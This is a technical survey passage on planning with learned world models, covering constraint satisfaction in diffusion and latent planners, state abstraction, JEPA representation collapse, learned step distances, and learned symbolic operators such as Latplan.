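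Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) argue in *DiRecT* that a partly denoised trajectory needn't obey the constraints. At each step, their method estimates the final trajectory, looks for a similar one that meets the constraints, and shifts the noisy trajectory by the difference. They tested it in two mazes with obstacles absent from the training data. The table shows averages over 100 trajectories per maze.

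| Method | Success, broad maze | Violations | Seconds | Success, narrow maze | Violations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0% | 45.9 | 0.3 | 0% | 103.9 | 0.3 |
| Gradient guidance | 4% | 25.5 | 3.6 | 0% | 51.3 | 3.6 |
| Projected diffusion | 22% | 42.0 | 46.4 | 78% | 37.3 | 112.9 |
| SafeDiffuser | 4% | 66.3 | 149.0 | 0% | 278.9 | 509.9 |
| DiRecT | 97% | 0.45 | 17.7 | 94% | 0.23 | 98.1 |

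The unconstrained planner never succeeded, but its task score was 1.60 in both mazes, close to DiRecT's 1.50 and 1.62. DiRecT took 56 times as long to plan in one maze and about 300 times as long in the other. It also needs the obstacles' exact positions, and its guarantee applies only if the solver finds a permitted trajectory in the last denoising step.

Guaranteeing that each plan satisfies the constraints also doesn't ensure the fewest violations in practice. According to *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025), projection tends to produce unnatural trajectories that work badly on a robot. The paper's method reduces violations overall, though it doesn't guarantee that any single plan satisfies the constraints.

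### When the plan consists of latent states

All these mechanisms need a way to measure the quantity in the rule, such as a distance, a temperature or the fuel left. A JEPA's latent state has no fixed coordinate for any of these quantities. LeWM's training loss, for example, depends on the distances between latent states and on their overall spread. Rotating the whole latent space and adjusting the dynamics network to match would leave that loss unchanged, so training does not give any single coordinate a fixed meaning.

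Someone therefore has to train another network to read the quantity from the latent state. The planner then checks

g(decoder(ẑ[t])) ≥ 0

for each predicted latent state ẑ[t]. This check can pass a dangerous plan if the decoder misreads the state or the world model predicts the wrong one. It can also fail because the encoder never captured the information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that two histories may look the same for predicting reward but differ in something that decides which action is safe. Value-equivalent models like MuZero's are especially exposed to this, since they keep only what matters for reward.

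Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, demonstrated the problem with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. With a world model trained on colour images, it failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an additional infrared camera, it always lifted the pan in time. A classifier on the colour features detected overheating with 87% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

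The missing sensor isn't always necessary at run time. When the model received only colour images but had to predict infrared images during training, the arm again lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than it needed to.

In a second task, the arm poured from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it had to avoid spills. The researchers set the threshold for stopping a pour so that about 12% of spills would get through. With a full bottle, the arm spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials, whether or not it had a touch sensor. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the version with the sensor allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only version 18%. Calibration kept spills near the target rate, but without the touch sensor it also blocked most harmless actions.

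One advantage of learned constraints is that they can express rules nobody knows how to write as a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a failure classifier on latent states, and *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses a learned estimate of future safety as the barrier function. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a constraint with an image of the situation to avoid.

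When the rule has a formula, decoding the prediction into physical units allows a more explicit guarantee. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) leaves LeWM unchanged and trains two networks on top of it. One converts a latent rollout into the predicted motion of a vehicle, and the other marks unsafe areas in the current camera image.

They then measure the error in the predicted motion on N held-out trajectories. For each trajectory, they scale every error by its typical size and record the largest over all steps and coordinates. The safety margin is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these N errors. For N = 99 and α = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest, and a new trajectory of the same kind stays within this margin at every step with probability at least 95%. The planner accepts a manoeuvre only if every position within the margin is safe and the vehicle can still stop safely afterwards.

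In a tractor-trailer parking task, the shield raised the success rate from 60.4% to 82.3% and lowered the share of unsafe trials from 34.4% to zero. The complete system had no violations in 288 trials across three parking tasks, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence.

The margin's guarantee depends on the new trajectory resembling the calibration trajectories. A planner examines many candidates and keeps the one that looks best, which may have an unusually large error. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover all candidates at once, and that applying it to the chosen plan requires an extra assumption. They also assume that obstacles stand still.

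### LeCun's guardrail costs

LeCun proposes to write the rules into the planner's objective. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, he added "guardrail" costs to the task cost. These are immutable terms that apply to the whole predicted trajectory and at every level of a hierarchical planner:

total cost = task cost + Σ over t of guardrail(s[t])

The planner's rules extend the hard-wired "intrinsic cost" module in LeCun's 2022 paper, so further training can't erode them. An engineer can add a new rule without retraining the world model, and the planner checks the rules before it acts.

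As written, though, the sum includes the guardrails only as penalties. Training doesn't change an immutable term, but a large enough improvement in the task cost can still outweigh it. Making the guardrails hard constraints would fix this but would also make the search harder.

A more serious difficulty is that the guardrail must take predicted latent states as input to check a plan in advance, and a fixed formula can't be meaningfully applied to coordinates whose meanings are set arbitrarily during training. A decoder could translate those states into known quantities, but it would have to be learned, so part of the guardrail would be trainable again. A guardrail that uses sensor readings directly avoids this problem, but it can only detect a violation that is already happening.

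The search can also exploit the world model's errors to lower the guardrail cost, just as it does with the task cost. A fixed collision cost wouldn't have helped in the ball-and-cup task, because the model predicted no collision. LeCun's "critic", which is itself a trained network, handles violations beyond the planning horizon.

An essay titled *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* raises the separate objection that nobody knows how to specify the intrinsic cost correctly. This matters most for broad rules such as "do no harm". For narrow rules such as "keep 50 centimetres from people", the main obstacle is measuring the distance. JEPA-Shield is a partial solution because it keeps its rules fixed in physical units and measures the decoder's errors. But its guarantee is probabilistic and depends on assumptions, so it is weaker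 than safety by design.

### Rules written in symbols

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (Du, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules in a hand-written symbolic model instead of using latent states. The model is written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems in the style of STRIPS. In one domain, a robot may put bottles on boxes but not boxes on bottles, and it must remove a bottle before pushing the box underneath. An ordinary symbolic planner searches for the plan, so every action has to meet its preconditions.

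The neural network only makes the search smaller. It scores each object by how likely the plan is to need it, and the planner starts with the objects named in the goal and adds others in order of score. Bad scores can slow the planner or leave it without a solution, but they shouldn't produce an illegal plan, at least where preconditions only require certain facts to be true. In that case, any plan that works in the smaller problem also works in the full one, because removing objects only removes facts.

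Earlier versions trained the network on plans for the full problem. Du and colleagues' system, iFlax, trains it on plans for the reduced problems that the network's own scores produce. The network learns to predict 1 for objects in the resulting plan and 0 for all others. As with MuZero, no gradient has to pass through the search. If the planner gets stuck, iFlax runs three recovery attempts in parallel. The first adds objects that seem to be missing, the second rebuilds the object set from a simplified version of the task, and the third goes back a step and adds objects one at a time.

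The main test was MazeNamo, in which a robot must move obstacles out of its way. After training on 200 easy 8 × 8 mazes, iFlax failed to find a plan in time in 2.8% of larger mazes, compared with 14.0% for its predecessor Flax and 42.2% for LAMA, a classical planner that considers all the objects. iFlax also needed 57% less planning time than Flax. On the hardest 15 × 15 mazes, with about 360 objects, LAMA never finished within 40 seconds, while Flax failed in 39.3% of cases and iFlax in 6.8%. Flax improved less when only one of the two new components was added. Its failure rate was 8.6% with only the recovery attempts and 12.3% with only the new training.

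Other domains were harder. In SokoMindPlus, where a wrong push can be irreversible, iFlax failed in 35.3% of cases, down from 58.7% for Flax. The researchers also ran the system in offices and warehouse-like rooms on a four-legged robot with an arm, where one plan was a fixed sequence of 51 skills.

The rules hold only if the symbols describe the room accurately. In the simulated robot tests, the system read object positions directly from the simulator, while the real robot relied on a scene description built from camera scans. If that description labels a bottle as a box, a plan can satisfy every written rule and still put a box on a bottle. Du and colleagues also note that the symbolic model can't represent continuous motion, so the planner may choose an action that the model allows but the arm can't carry out.

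## Learning abstract states that are fit for planning

The iFlax planner works with facts such as "the bottle is on the box", and a person decided which facts to include. Those facts define an abstraction that treats all situations in which the same facts hold as one, whatever the lighting or the carpet. A system that learns from images has to find such a description itself. If the description omits something a plan depends on, no amount of search will make up for it.

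### When merging states costs nothing

Let φ be a function that maps every detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). States with the same φ(s) form a class, and the planner can't tell them apart. Planning over classes loses nothing if any two merged states s₁ and s₂ satisfy, for every action a and every class c,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ over s′ in c of P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ over s′ in c of P(s′ | s₂, a)

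States merged into one class must, for each action, give the same reward and have the same chance of leading into each class. They may lead to different states within the next class. With one step left, merged states have equal values because their rewards are equal. With two steps left, their values are still equal because they also have the same chance of reaching each class, and the states in a class have equal one-step values. The same argument extends to any number of steps, so the best plan for a class is the best plan for every state in it. This relation is called bisimulation. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) illustrates it with a room of dirty dishes, where the classes depend on where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but not on the wallpaper.

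Two real situations are seldom exactly alike, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, let both sides of each equation differ by up to ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, following the best abstract plan then costs at most

2ε (1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

where N is the number of detailed states. At ε = 0 the loss is zero. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) gives a tighter version, with (1 − γ)² in the denominator and the number of abstract states in place of N.

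### Leg pose and a held key

Suppose a walking robot has to cross a maze of 20 cells with a locked door in the middle. Its legs can be in 100 poses, and it either holds the key or doesn't, which makes 20 × 100 × 2 = 4,000 detailed states. If the actions are "walk to the next cell" and a controller moves the legs, the pose changes neither the reward nor the next cell. Dropping the pose leaves 40 abstract states and loses nothing the planner needs. If the actions are motor torques, the same torque has different effects in different poses, so the abstract state has to include the pose. Whether φ is good depends on the actions the planner chooses between.

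In practice, a slippery pose might change the outcome slightly. For ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.9, the tighter bound allows a loss of 0.72 out of a possible 10, while the older one allows 720, which is too large to be informative. Even the tighter bound reaches 7.2 at ε = 0.001, so it is more useful for explaining what φ must preserve than as a guarantee for a trained network.

Dropping the key from the abstract state, by contrast, gives ε = 1, because pushing the door from the cell in front of it leads to the next room with probability 1 if the robot holds the key and 0 if it doesn't. If the robot held the key on half of its recorded visits, the abstract model predicts that a push opens the door half the time. Under this model, getting through takes two pushes on average, so the planner never sends the robot to fetch the key. Replanning doesn't help, since the abstract state is the same after every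 failed push. The abstract state must also record whether the robot holds the key in every cell from which it can walk to the door, because otherwise one abstract state would lead to two different ones.

Abel and colleagues saw a similar effect in Taxi, a small test problem in which a taxi delivers passengers. They merged states whose optimal action values differed by at most ε. The resulting policy stayed as good as before up to an ε of about 0.02, but its value dropped sharply slightly beyond that. They attribute the drop to losing information the taxi needs to reach the goal. In random environments with many near-optimal policies, the value declined gradually.

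These abstractions were built by first solving the whole task, which a real planner can't do. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) therefore requires an abstraction to be efficient to learn and to shorten planning or learning, as well as to support near-optimal behaviour.

### What each training signal keeps

An encoder is a function φ that maps each state to a vector. It effectively merges two states when it gives them nearly the same vector. Which states it merges depends on its training loss.

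**Pixel reconstruction** trains the latent state to contain enough information to redraw the image. This prevents the encoder from mapping every image to the same state. But the loss weights all pixels equally, whether or not they matter for the plan. A key that covers 20 pixels of a 224 × 224 image takes up 0.04% of it, while patterned wallpaper may cover half. Predicting images is also slow. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans with latent states, needs about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with generated pixels.

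**Latent prediction**, the JEPA approach, trains the model only to predict the next latent state. On its own, this loss has a trivial solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector. The prediction is then always right, but the latent state contains no information about the image. In terms of φ, a constant encoder satisfies the transition condition because there is only one class and every action leads to it. Only the reward condition rules this encoder out, and a JEPA trains without rewards.

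Something else therefore has to keep states apart. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, the paper that introduced LeWM, use the loss

L = ‖ẑ[t+1] − z[t+1]‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

where Z is a batch of latent states. SIGReg projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the numbers along each direction are from a standard bell curve. A collapsed batch gives a single spike in every direction and gets a large penalty. A distribution that has the right bell curve in every direction must be an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same spread in all directions. Only the weight λ needs tuning.

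The regulariser forces the latent states to spread out but doesn't determine what the differences between them represent. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that some encoders avoid collapse but still omit physical variables needed for planning.

**Inverse dynamics** trains a small extra network to predict the action from two consecutive latent states. A constant encoder fails at this, and so does any encoder that drops what the actions change. The weakness is that the encoder can drop what the actions don't change, as shown by an older experiment by Vlad Sobal and colleagues that *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses. The images contained a stationary dot, a dot that the actions moved and a dot that moved at random. From the latent states of a predictive model, a probe located the stationary dot with an error of 0.066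 but did no better than chance (0.235) on the other two. With inverse dynamics, the error was 0.035 for the controlled dot and 0.272 for the stationary one. In the maze, an encoder trained this way would tend to keep the leg pose and might lose the door.

MuZero's value-equivalent training supplies the missing reward condition, but only for the task it trains on. A planner that should accept any goal image has to account for every difference that a goal might depend on, and no loss without rewards can identify those differences.

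### Flat latent world models in use

Four models established the approach to flat planning, in which a planner searches over primitive actions at a single timescale. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) compares how these models avoid collapse.

| Model | Encoder | Protection against collapse |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Pretrained on images, then frozen | The encoder can't change |
| V-JEPA 2 | Pretrained on video; action predictor added later | A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the targets, and no gradient flows through them |
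| PLDM | Trained together with the predictor | Several terms for variance, covariance, smoothness and inverse dynamics |
| LeWM | Trained together with the predictor | SIGReg |

LeWM is small, with 15 million weights and latent states of 192 numbers, and it trains on a single GPU in a few hours. Maes and colleagues report an 18% higher success rate than PLDM on PushT. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm, but LeWM planned up to 48 times faster, in under a second. LeWM did worst relative to its rivals in TwoRoom, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that images that vary only in the agent's two-dimensional position are hard to spread over a 192-dimensional Gaussian.

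These results are for nearby goals. In tests by You, Tao and colleagues (*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, 2026), LeWM reached 91% of TwoRoom goals 25 steps away but only 27% of those 75 steps away.

On simulated robot-arm tasks in *Slot-JEPA* (2026), V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35.2% of trials overall and in none of the trials that required placing an object. A model that represents the scene as objects succeeded in 86.1% of trials overall and 76.7% of the placing trials. Replacing only V-JEPA's predictor raised its overall success rate to 58.3%, so the encoder was not the only problem.

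*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gains over earlier JEPAs, from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on goals 100 steps away. Its model also learns to generate likely actions, and the planner chooses only among these. Since good proposals help a planner even when the world model is unchanged, the gains can't all be attributed to better latent states.

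### Why latent distance misleads around a wall

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) used a reproduction of LeWM in TwoRoom to measure the latent distance that the model's planner minimises. The average was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, rose to 20.7 for positions 100 to 120 units apart, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. Far from the goal, the planner could therefore reduce this distance by moving further away. Yet a linear readout recovered the agent's position almost perfectly from the same latent states, so the encoder had kept that information.

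The training loss could plausibly explain why the distance levels off, though Singh leaves the cause open. The prediction loss directly links only states that are one step apart, while SIGReg pushes the overall distribution of states towards a Gaussian. Two unrelated points from a standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions are about √(2 × 192) = 19.6 apart, nearly always within about 2 of that figure, which is close to the plateau in Singh's data. Once two states are far enough apart in time to be effectively unrelated, another 50 steps hardly change the distance.

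The wall adds a second error, because two images of the agent on either side of it may differ by only a few pixels even though the walk through the door is long. At equal distances in the arena, Singh found that latent distance was 4% lower across the wall than within a room. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found the opposite in one LeWM checkpoint, where positions across the wall were 1.79 times as far apart. But nothing in the loss requires the encoder to account for the wall. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes the same kind of misleading cost with two pretrained image encoders, I-JEPA and DINOv2.

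You et al. interpret the latent states as points on a curved surface. Straight-line distance is accurate for close neighbours but cuts through the empty space between distant parts of the surface. Without further training, their method links each latent state from the training data to its nearest neighbours and measures the shortest path along the links. In TwoRoom, this raised success from 27% to 95% on goals 75 steps away. On Cube and PushT, it raised success by about 15 percentage points at the longest distances, where planning still often failed with either distance measure. The graph distance also beat straight-line distance when the real simulator replaced the predictor, so it does more than compensate for prediction errors.

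### Distances that count steps

Another remedy is to learn how many steps separate two states. Recorded trajectories provide the labels for free, since each frame has a position in time. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, take an anchor state from a trajectory, a near state k steps later and a far state some steps after that. They train a small network f on top of frozen LeWM latent states with the loss

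max(0, m + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far))

where d is proportional to the distance between the outputs of f. The loss is zero once the far state is at least a margin m further from the anchor than the near state. The planner then minimises d to the goal, and the encoder and predictor stay as they were. The table shows success rates in percent on 50 problems per task.

| Task | Latent distance | Learned step distance |
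|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | 18.0 | 58.7 |
| Cube | 32.0 | 63.3 |
| Four rooms | 40.7 | 78.7 |
| PushT | 40.0 | 51.3 |
| Average | 32.7 | 63.0 |

The average is close to that of a three-level hierarchy of world models on the same problems. On Cube, however, Yu and Ye also shortened the planning horizon from four model steps to two, so the new distance may not account for the whole gain. When they applied the distance to every predicted state instead of the last one or two, success on Cube fell to 4%. The arm has to approach and grasp the cube before it can move the cube closer to its target, and applying the distance to every state penalised that preparation.

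Singh's version learned to estimate the number of frames between two states, and its estimates were 24% higher for pairs on opposite sides of the wall. Using this estimate as the planning cost raised success on goals 100 steps away from 26% to 98%. A cost based on the decoded position, which cannot represent the wall, reached 88%. But with the original LeWM weights, the position cost did better, reaching 70% against 34% for the learned cost. The predictor in those weights was less accurate, and the learned cost became unreliable on the predicted states that the planner has to score. Training the learned cost on predicted states as well reduced this error but did not close the gap in success. These results come from one environment, with 50 problems per comparison and one training run per model.

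Step distances also have limits. Recorded steps reflect how the data were collected, so two places look farther apart if the robot moved slowly between them. The distances of Yu and Ye and of Singh are also symmetric, like that of Wang and colleagues. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) describes Temporal-Distance-JEPA, which learns a directed cost to avoid this symmetry. And if the encoder has discarded information about a key, a distance trained on its frozen latent states can't recover it.

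### Slow-feature collapse on robot video

Most of these tests use one camera and one background. DROID is a collection of recordings of real robot arms in which the room, the lighting and the objects change from episode to episode. When Zhang and colleagues trained LeWM on it, the encoder retained information about the scene but not about the arm.

The loss permits this even with SIGReg. The encoder can give each episode its own fixed vector, determined by the background. Within an episode the next latent state then equals the current one, so a predictor that copies its input makes no error. Across episodes the vectors can follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, so the regulariser adds no penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that no regulariser based only on the overall distribution of latent states can exclude this solution, which they call slow-feature collapse. Like a constant encoder,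 it satisfies the transition condition for φ exactly, because no action changes the background. Using the same background in every episode prevents this collapse, because a single repeated vector can't form a Gaussian distribution. This is why the problem never appeared in the standard simulated tasks.

To measure the damage, they compared planned arm movements with those of the human operator in 16 held-out recordings:

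fidelity = 1 − (distance from planned path to operator's path) / (distance from no movement to operator's path)

Fidelity is 100% for a perfect copy and 0% for an arm that never moves. Without the inverse-dynamics loss, the plans were no better than not moving. In a series of longer runs, fidelity peaked at about 8% early in training and ended at −81%. By then the predictor had almost stopped using the actions, since replacing them with actions from another episode changed its predictions by about 1%. Adding the inverse-dynamics loss raised fidelity to 31%.

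The inverse-dynamics term prevents this collapse because a latent state that stays constant within an episode contains no information about each action. If actions have unit variance and the scene doesn't predict them, the inverse-dynamics error for such a state can't fall below 1, so with a weight of 50, collapse adds at least 50 to the loss. The SIGReg regulariser was still necessary. Without it, the latent states used the equivalent of only 1 to 14 of their 384 dimensions, whatever the weight on inverse dynamics. But *Sensorimotor World Models* avoids collapse with inverse dynamics alone, so the right combination seems to depend on the data.

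No robot carried out the DROID plans, and the 31% fidelity doesn't measure how often they would succeed. When Zhang and colleagues checked the measure on the simulated cube task, no plan below a certain fidelity succeeded, but most plans above it also failed. Low fidelity is therefore more reliable evidence that a planner is bad than high fidelity is that it is good.

LeWM can collapse when only a small part of the image changes, as well as in varied scenes. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) found that small changes led to collapse even with three times the usual weight on SIGReg. It likewise adds an inverse-dynamics loss.

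This repair needs recordings of the actions, which ordinary video lacks. Zhang and colleagues instead tried rewarding any change between consecutive latent states. This kept the predictor from copying its input, but the plans were not clearly better than leaving the arm still at any of the three reward strengths they tested, because random motion satisfies the reward as well as the arm's motion does. *MotionJEPA* (2026) proposes another loss that needs no action labels, which trains the model to predict an encoding of the difference between two images.

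## Learning symbols that a classical planner can use

A planner that works with latent vectors relies on the distance between them, which can be misleading when a wall or locked door is in the way. A classical planner avoids this problem by searching over statements that are either true or false. Du and colleagues supplied these statements by hand for iFlax, while other researchers have tried to learn them from data.

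### What the planner needs and what it offers

A predicate is a statement with a gap for an object, such as DoorClosed(X). An operator is a STRIPS-style action written with predicates. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) gives the example of OpenDoor(X), an operator with the preconditions DoorUnlocked(X) and DoorClosed(X). Its only effect is to delete DoorClosed(X). This one operator covers every door in a building.

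If the operators are correct, a 1,000-step plan that meets all its preconditions is as certain to work as a two-step plan. A new goal is a new list of statements, so it requires no training.

Writing out the effects of actions also makes long plans easier to find. One common method is to assume that actions never delete facts, solve this much easier problem, and use the length of the solution to estimate the distance to the goal. Such estimates work in any domain, but Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* that they require explicit preconditions and effects. A network that only returns the next state is therefore not enough.

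### How skills determine the symbols

Whether a walking robot's abstract state can leave out its leg pose depends on the actions the planner chooses between. Konidaris and colleagues base a method on this observation, assuming that the robot already has a set of skills, which are options with known rules for starting and stopping. In their method, a symbol is a name for a set of detailed states, with a test of whether the current state belongs to that set.

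Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a locked door at the ten-metre mark and a key on a hook beside the door. It has two skills:

- "Fetch the key" can start anywhere in the corridor. It ends with the robot holding the key and standing between 9.6 and 9.9 metres.
- "Open the door" can start whenever the robot holds the key and stands between 9.5 and 10 metres.

Every possible outcome of "fetch the key" lies inside the start set of "open the door", so doing them in that order always works. The reverse order fails because a robot without the key is outside the start set of "open the door". The planner needs symbols only for these sets, so it can ignore the exact position, the joint angles and the camera image.

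For a longer plan, let Z[0] be the set of states in which the robot might begin, and let Z[i] be the set of all states in which it might be after skill i. The plan is certain to be executable exactly when

Z[i−1] ⊆ Start(skill i) for every i

The goal counts as a final skill that can start only in goal states. If some Z[i−1] contains a state outside the next skill's start set, the robot might get stuck there. Any correct test of a plan must therefore give the same answers as this one, which is why Konidaris and colleagues call these symbols both necessary and sufficient.

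The outcome sets could still be very complicated, since where a skill ends may depend on where it began. The method works best when a skill always ends in the same set of states. With n such skills, about n² comparisons are enough to determine which skill can follow which. A skill like "walk through the door you are facing" doesn't meet this condition, but the robot can treat it as a separate skill for each door. If a skill changes only some variables, the method produces ordinary PDDL operators.

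Konidaris and colleagues first built such a model by hand for a simulated playroom with 33 continuous measurements and 20 skills. One task was to make a toy monkey cry out, which required turning on music and then throwing a ball at a bell in the dark. A standard planner found a 13-skill plan in under 3 milliseconds.

### When a learned set is slightly wrong

The next version learned the sets from experience and failed. In the playroom, the robot can press a button when its hand is up to 0.05 units away, and the skill that moves the hand can stop at exactly that distance. But the learned start set for pressing extended only about 0.046 units on one side, so the moving skill's outcome set no longer fitted inside it. The planner would therefore have rejected a plan that works.

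The same thing happens in the corridor if the robot learns that "open the door" starts at 9.65 metres instead of 9.5. Konidaris and colleagues address this by replacing the sets with probabilities. If the robot's final positions are spread evenly between 9.6 and 9.9 metres, a sixth of them fall short of 9.65, so the planner gives the step a probability of 83% instead of ruling it out. Over five such steps, the probability falls to 40%. Small errors now do limited damage, but the planner no longer guarantees success.

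Using probabilities, an agent learned 345 rules from 4,000 skill executions in the Treasure Game, a computer game with ladders, doors, a key and a lock. With these rules, a standard planner took 0.18 seconds to plan how to fetch the treasure and return, a task that requires at least 42 skill executions, or about 3,800 primitive actions.

Konidaris and colleagues also used the method on a real robot that had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. After executing skills 167 times, the robot had learned 12 operators from depth images, its position and its joint angles. One operator correctly required the cupboard door to be closed before the robot could turn the light switch, because the open door blocks the way. Another wrongly included a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard flips the switch, an error caused by compressing the images.

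People supplied a lot of structure for this experiment. They programmed every skill, put visual tags next to the handles for the skills to detect, chose which skills to run, and added a memory for parts of the room that the camera couldn't see.

The symbols also limit the planner to states that the agent's skills can bring about, however easy other states are to describe. A new skill requires new symbols. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, Konidaris (2015) takes advantage of this to build a hierarchy, with the agent learning skills, building symbols for them, and then learning further skills on top of those symbols. *Learning Portable Representations* identifies another shortcoming, that the learned symbols are tied to the current task.

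### Latplan: from images to bits to a plan

Latplan, a system by Asai and colleagues, learns from pairs of images that show a puzzle before and after one legal move. It needs no skills and no labels for the moves.

An encoder turns each image into a string of bits, and a decoder redraws the image from the bits. Rounding a number to 0 or 1 has zero slope, so during training each bit is a soft value

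bit = sigmoid((l + noise) / T)

where l is the encoder's output and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training gradually lowers the temperature T, which pushes the values towards 0 or 1.

Another network sorts the moves into numbered actions. Its design limits each action to switching some bits on and others off, regardless of the current state, because a STRIPS operator can do nothing else. The networks train together, so the encoder has to find bits for which the real moves take this form. A further network of the same design predicts the earlier state from the later one, which provides the preconditions. The first version, which Asai and Fukunaga (2017) presented under the same title, learned the actions only as a black box.

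Latplan writes the result to a PDDL file, and the standard planner Fast Downward searches for a plan from the start image to the goal image. The decoder then turns each step into a picture. The table shows results with the most successful of four search methods, on 40 problems per row. In most rows, the shortest solution takes 7 or 14 moves.

| Puzzle | Plans found | Valid | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
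| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 34 | 33 | – |
| LightsOut | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| LightsOut, distorted image | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 15-puzzle, photograph | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| 8-puzzle, digits | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, digits, random goals | 36 | 33 | 11 |
| Sokoban | 40 | 39 | 38 |

Altogether, the planner found valid plans for 256 of the 280 problems. Another 14 plans follow every rule in the learned model but show an impossible move when decoded. The search method guarantees the shortest plan only within the learned model, and most valid plans for the 8-puzzle were longer than necessary. The totals also somewhat overstate typical performance, because for each puzzle Asai and colleagues report the trained network that solved the most test problems.

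A single wrong bit can ruin a plan. Some bits carry no information and hover between 0 and 1, so a little image noise flips them. The decoder learns to ignore these bits, so the image it reconstructs still looks right. But the planner treats two strings that differ in one bit as different states, and it may be able to reach only one of them. If each of 100 bits flipped independently with a probability of 0.1%, about one goal image in ten would produce the wrong string.

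Asai and colleagues address this with a training penalty that keeps a bit at 0 unless there is a reason in the image to set it to 1. The penalty made disconnected search spaces rarer and raised the total number of valid plans from 248 to 256. The number rose from 32 to 39 for Sokoban but fell from 36 to 32 for the photograph puzzle.

Latplan also lacks predicates that take objects as arguments. Its Blocksworld file contains 2,366 separate actions, and adding a block requires retraining from scratch. The user must supply a complete goal image and can't ask only for three tiles to be in the right place. Latplan also seldom solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi with four discs and four pegs, even though it has only 256 states. One possible reason is that some features, such as the smallest disc near the top of the image, rarely appear in the training data.

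### Abstract plans that cannot be carried out

A planner can solve a puzzle from pictures alone, but a robot also has to decide where to grip a bottle and where to put it down. In bilevel planning, a symbolic planner first finds a sequence of operators, such as "pick up the bottle, place it on the shelf". A sampler then proposes numbers for each step, such as a grip angle and a position on the shelf, and the planner checks whether the step would work. If it wouldn't, the sampler tries other numbers. After repeated failures, the planner changes the numbers of an earlier step or looks for a different sequence of operators.

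This backtracking is necessary because a plan can satisfy every precondition and still be physically impossible. For example, if no predicate records free space, the planner may try to put an object on a full shelf. Detecting such failures can take a lot of computation. With five steps and ten candidate settings for each, a simple search may try 100,000 combinations before rejecting the sequence. Even then, the sampler may have missed settings that would have worked.

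Better predicates lead to fewer dead ends. With a predicate for free space on the shelf, the symbolic planner would start by removing a box. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) chooses predicates by how quickly they let the planner find a working plan. Measuring this directly would require training new samplers and running the planner for every candidate set of predicates, so the method estimates planning time from demonstrations. It learns the operators and samplers afterwards. Unlike pixel reconstruction, this criterion keeps a fact only if it helps with planning.

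*Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) trains neural networks as predicates. In a task that involves climbing and carrying, the "drop" action requires two invented predicates to be true, and only certain other actions, such as walking to the right place, make them true. The planner uses these unnamed predicates to put the actions in a workable order. It also uses them to check whether a sampled step has succeeded, so it can discard bad samples early.

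Another way to avoid impossible plans is to train the skills to match the symbols. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) starts with given predicates and learns skills from demonstrations. One skill begins when the robot's hand is empty and ends when it has grasped a stick. Lee, Katz and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models*, derive a skill from each hand-written operator and penalise it during training for changing facts that the operator should leave unchanged. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns the symbols and the skills together from raw demonstrations. These methods make the operators more accurate, but a plan can still fail if it depends on a physical detail that no predicate records.

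### Predicates proposed by vision-language models

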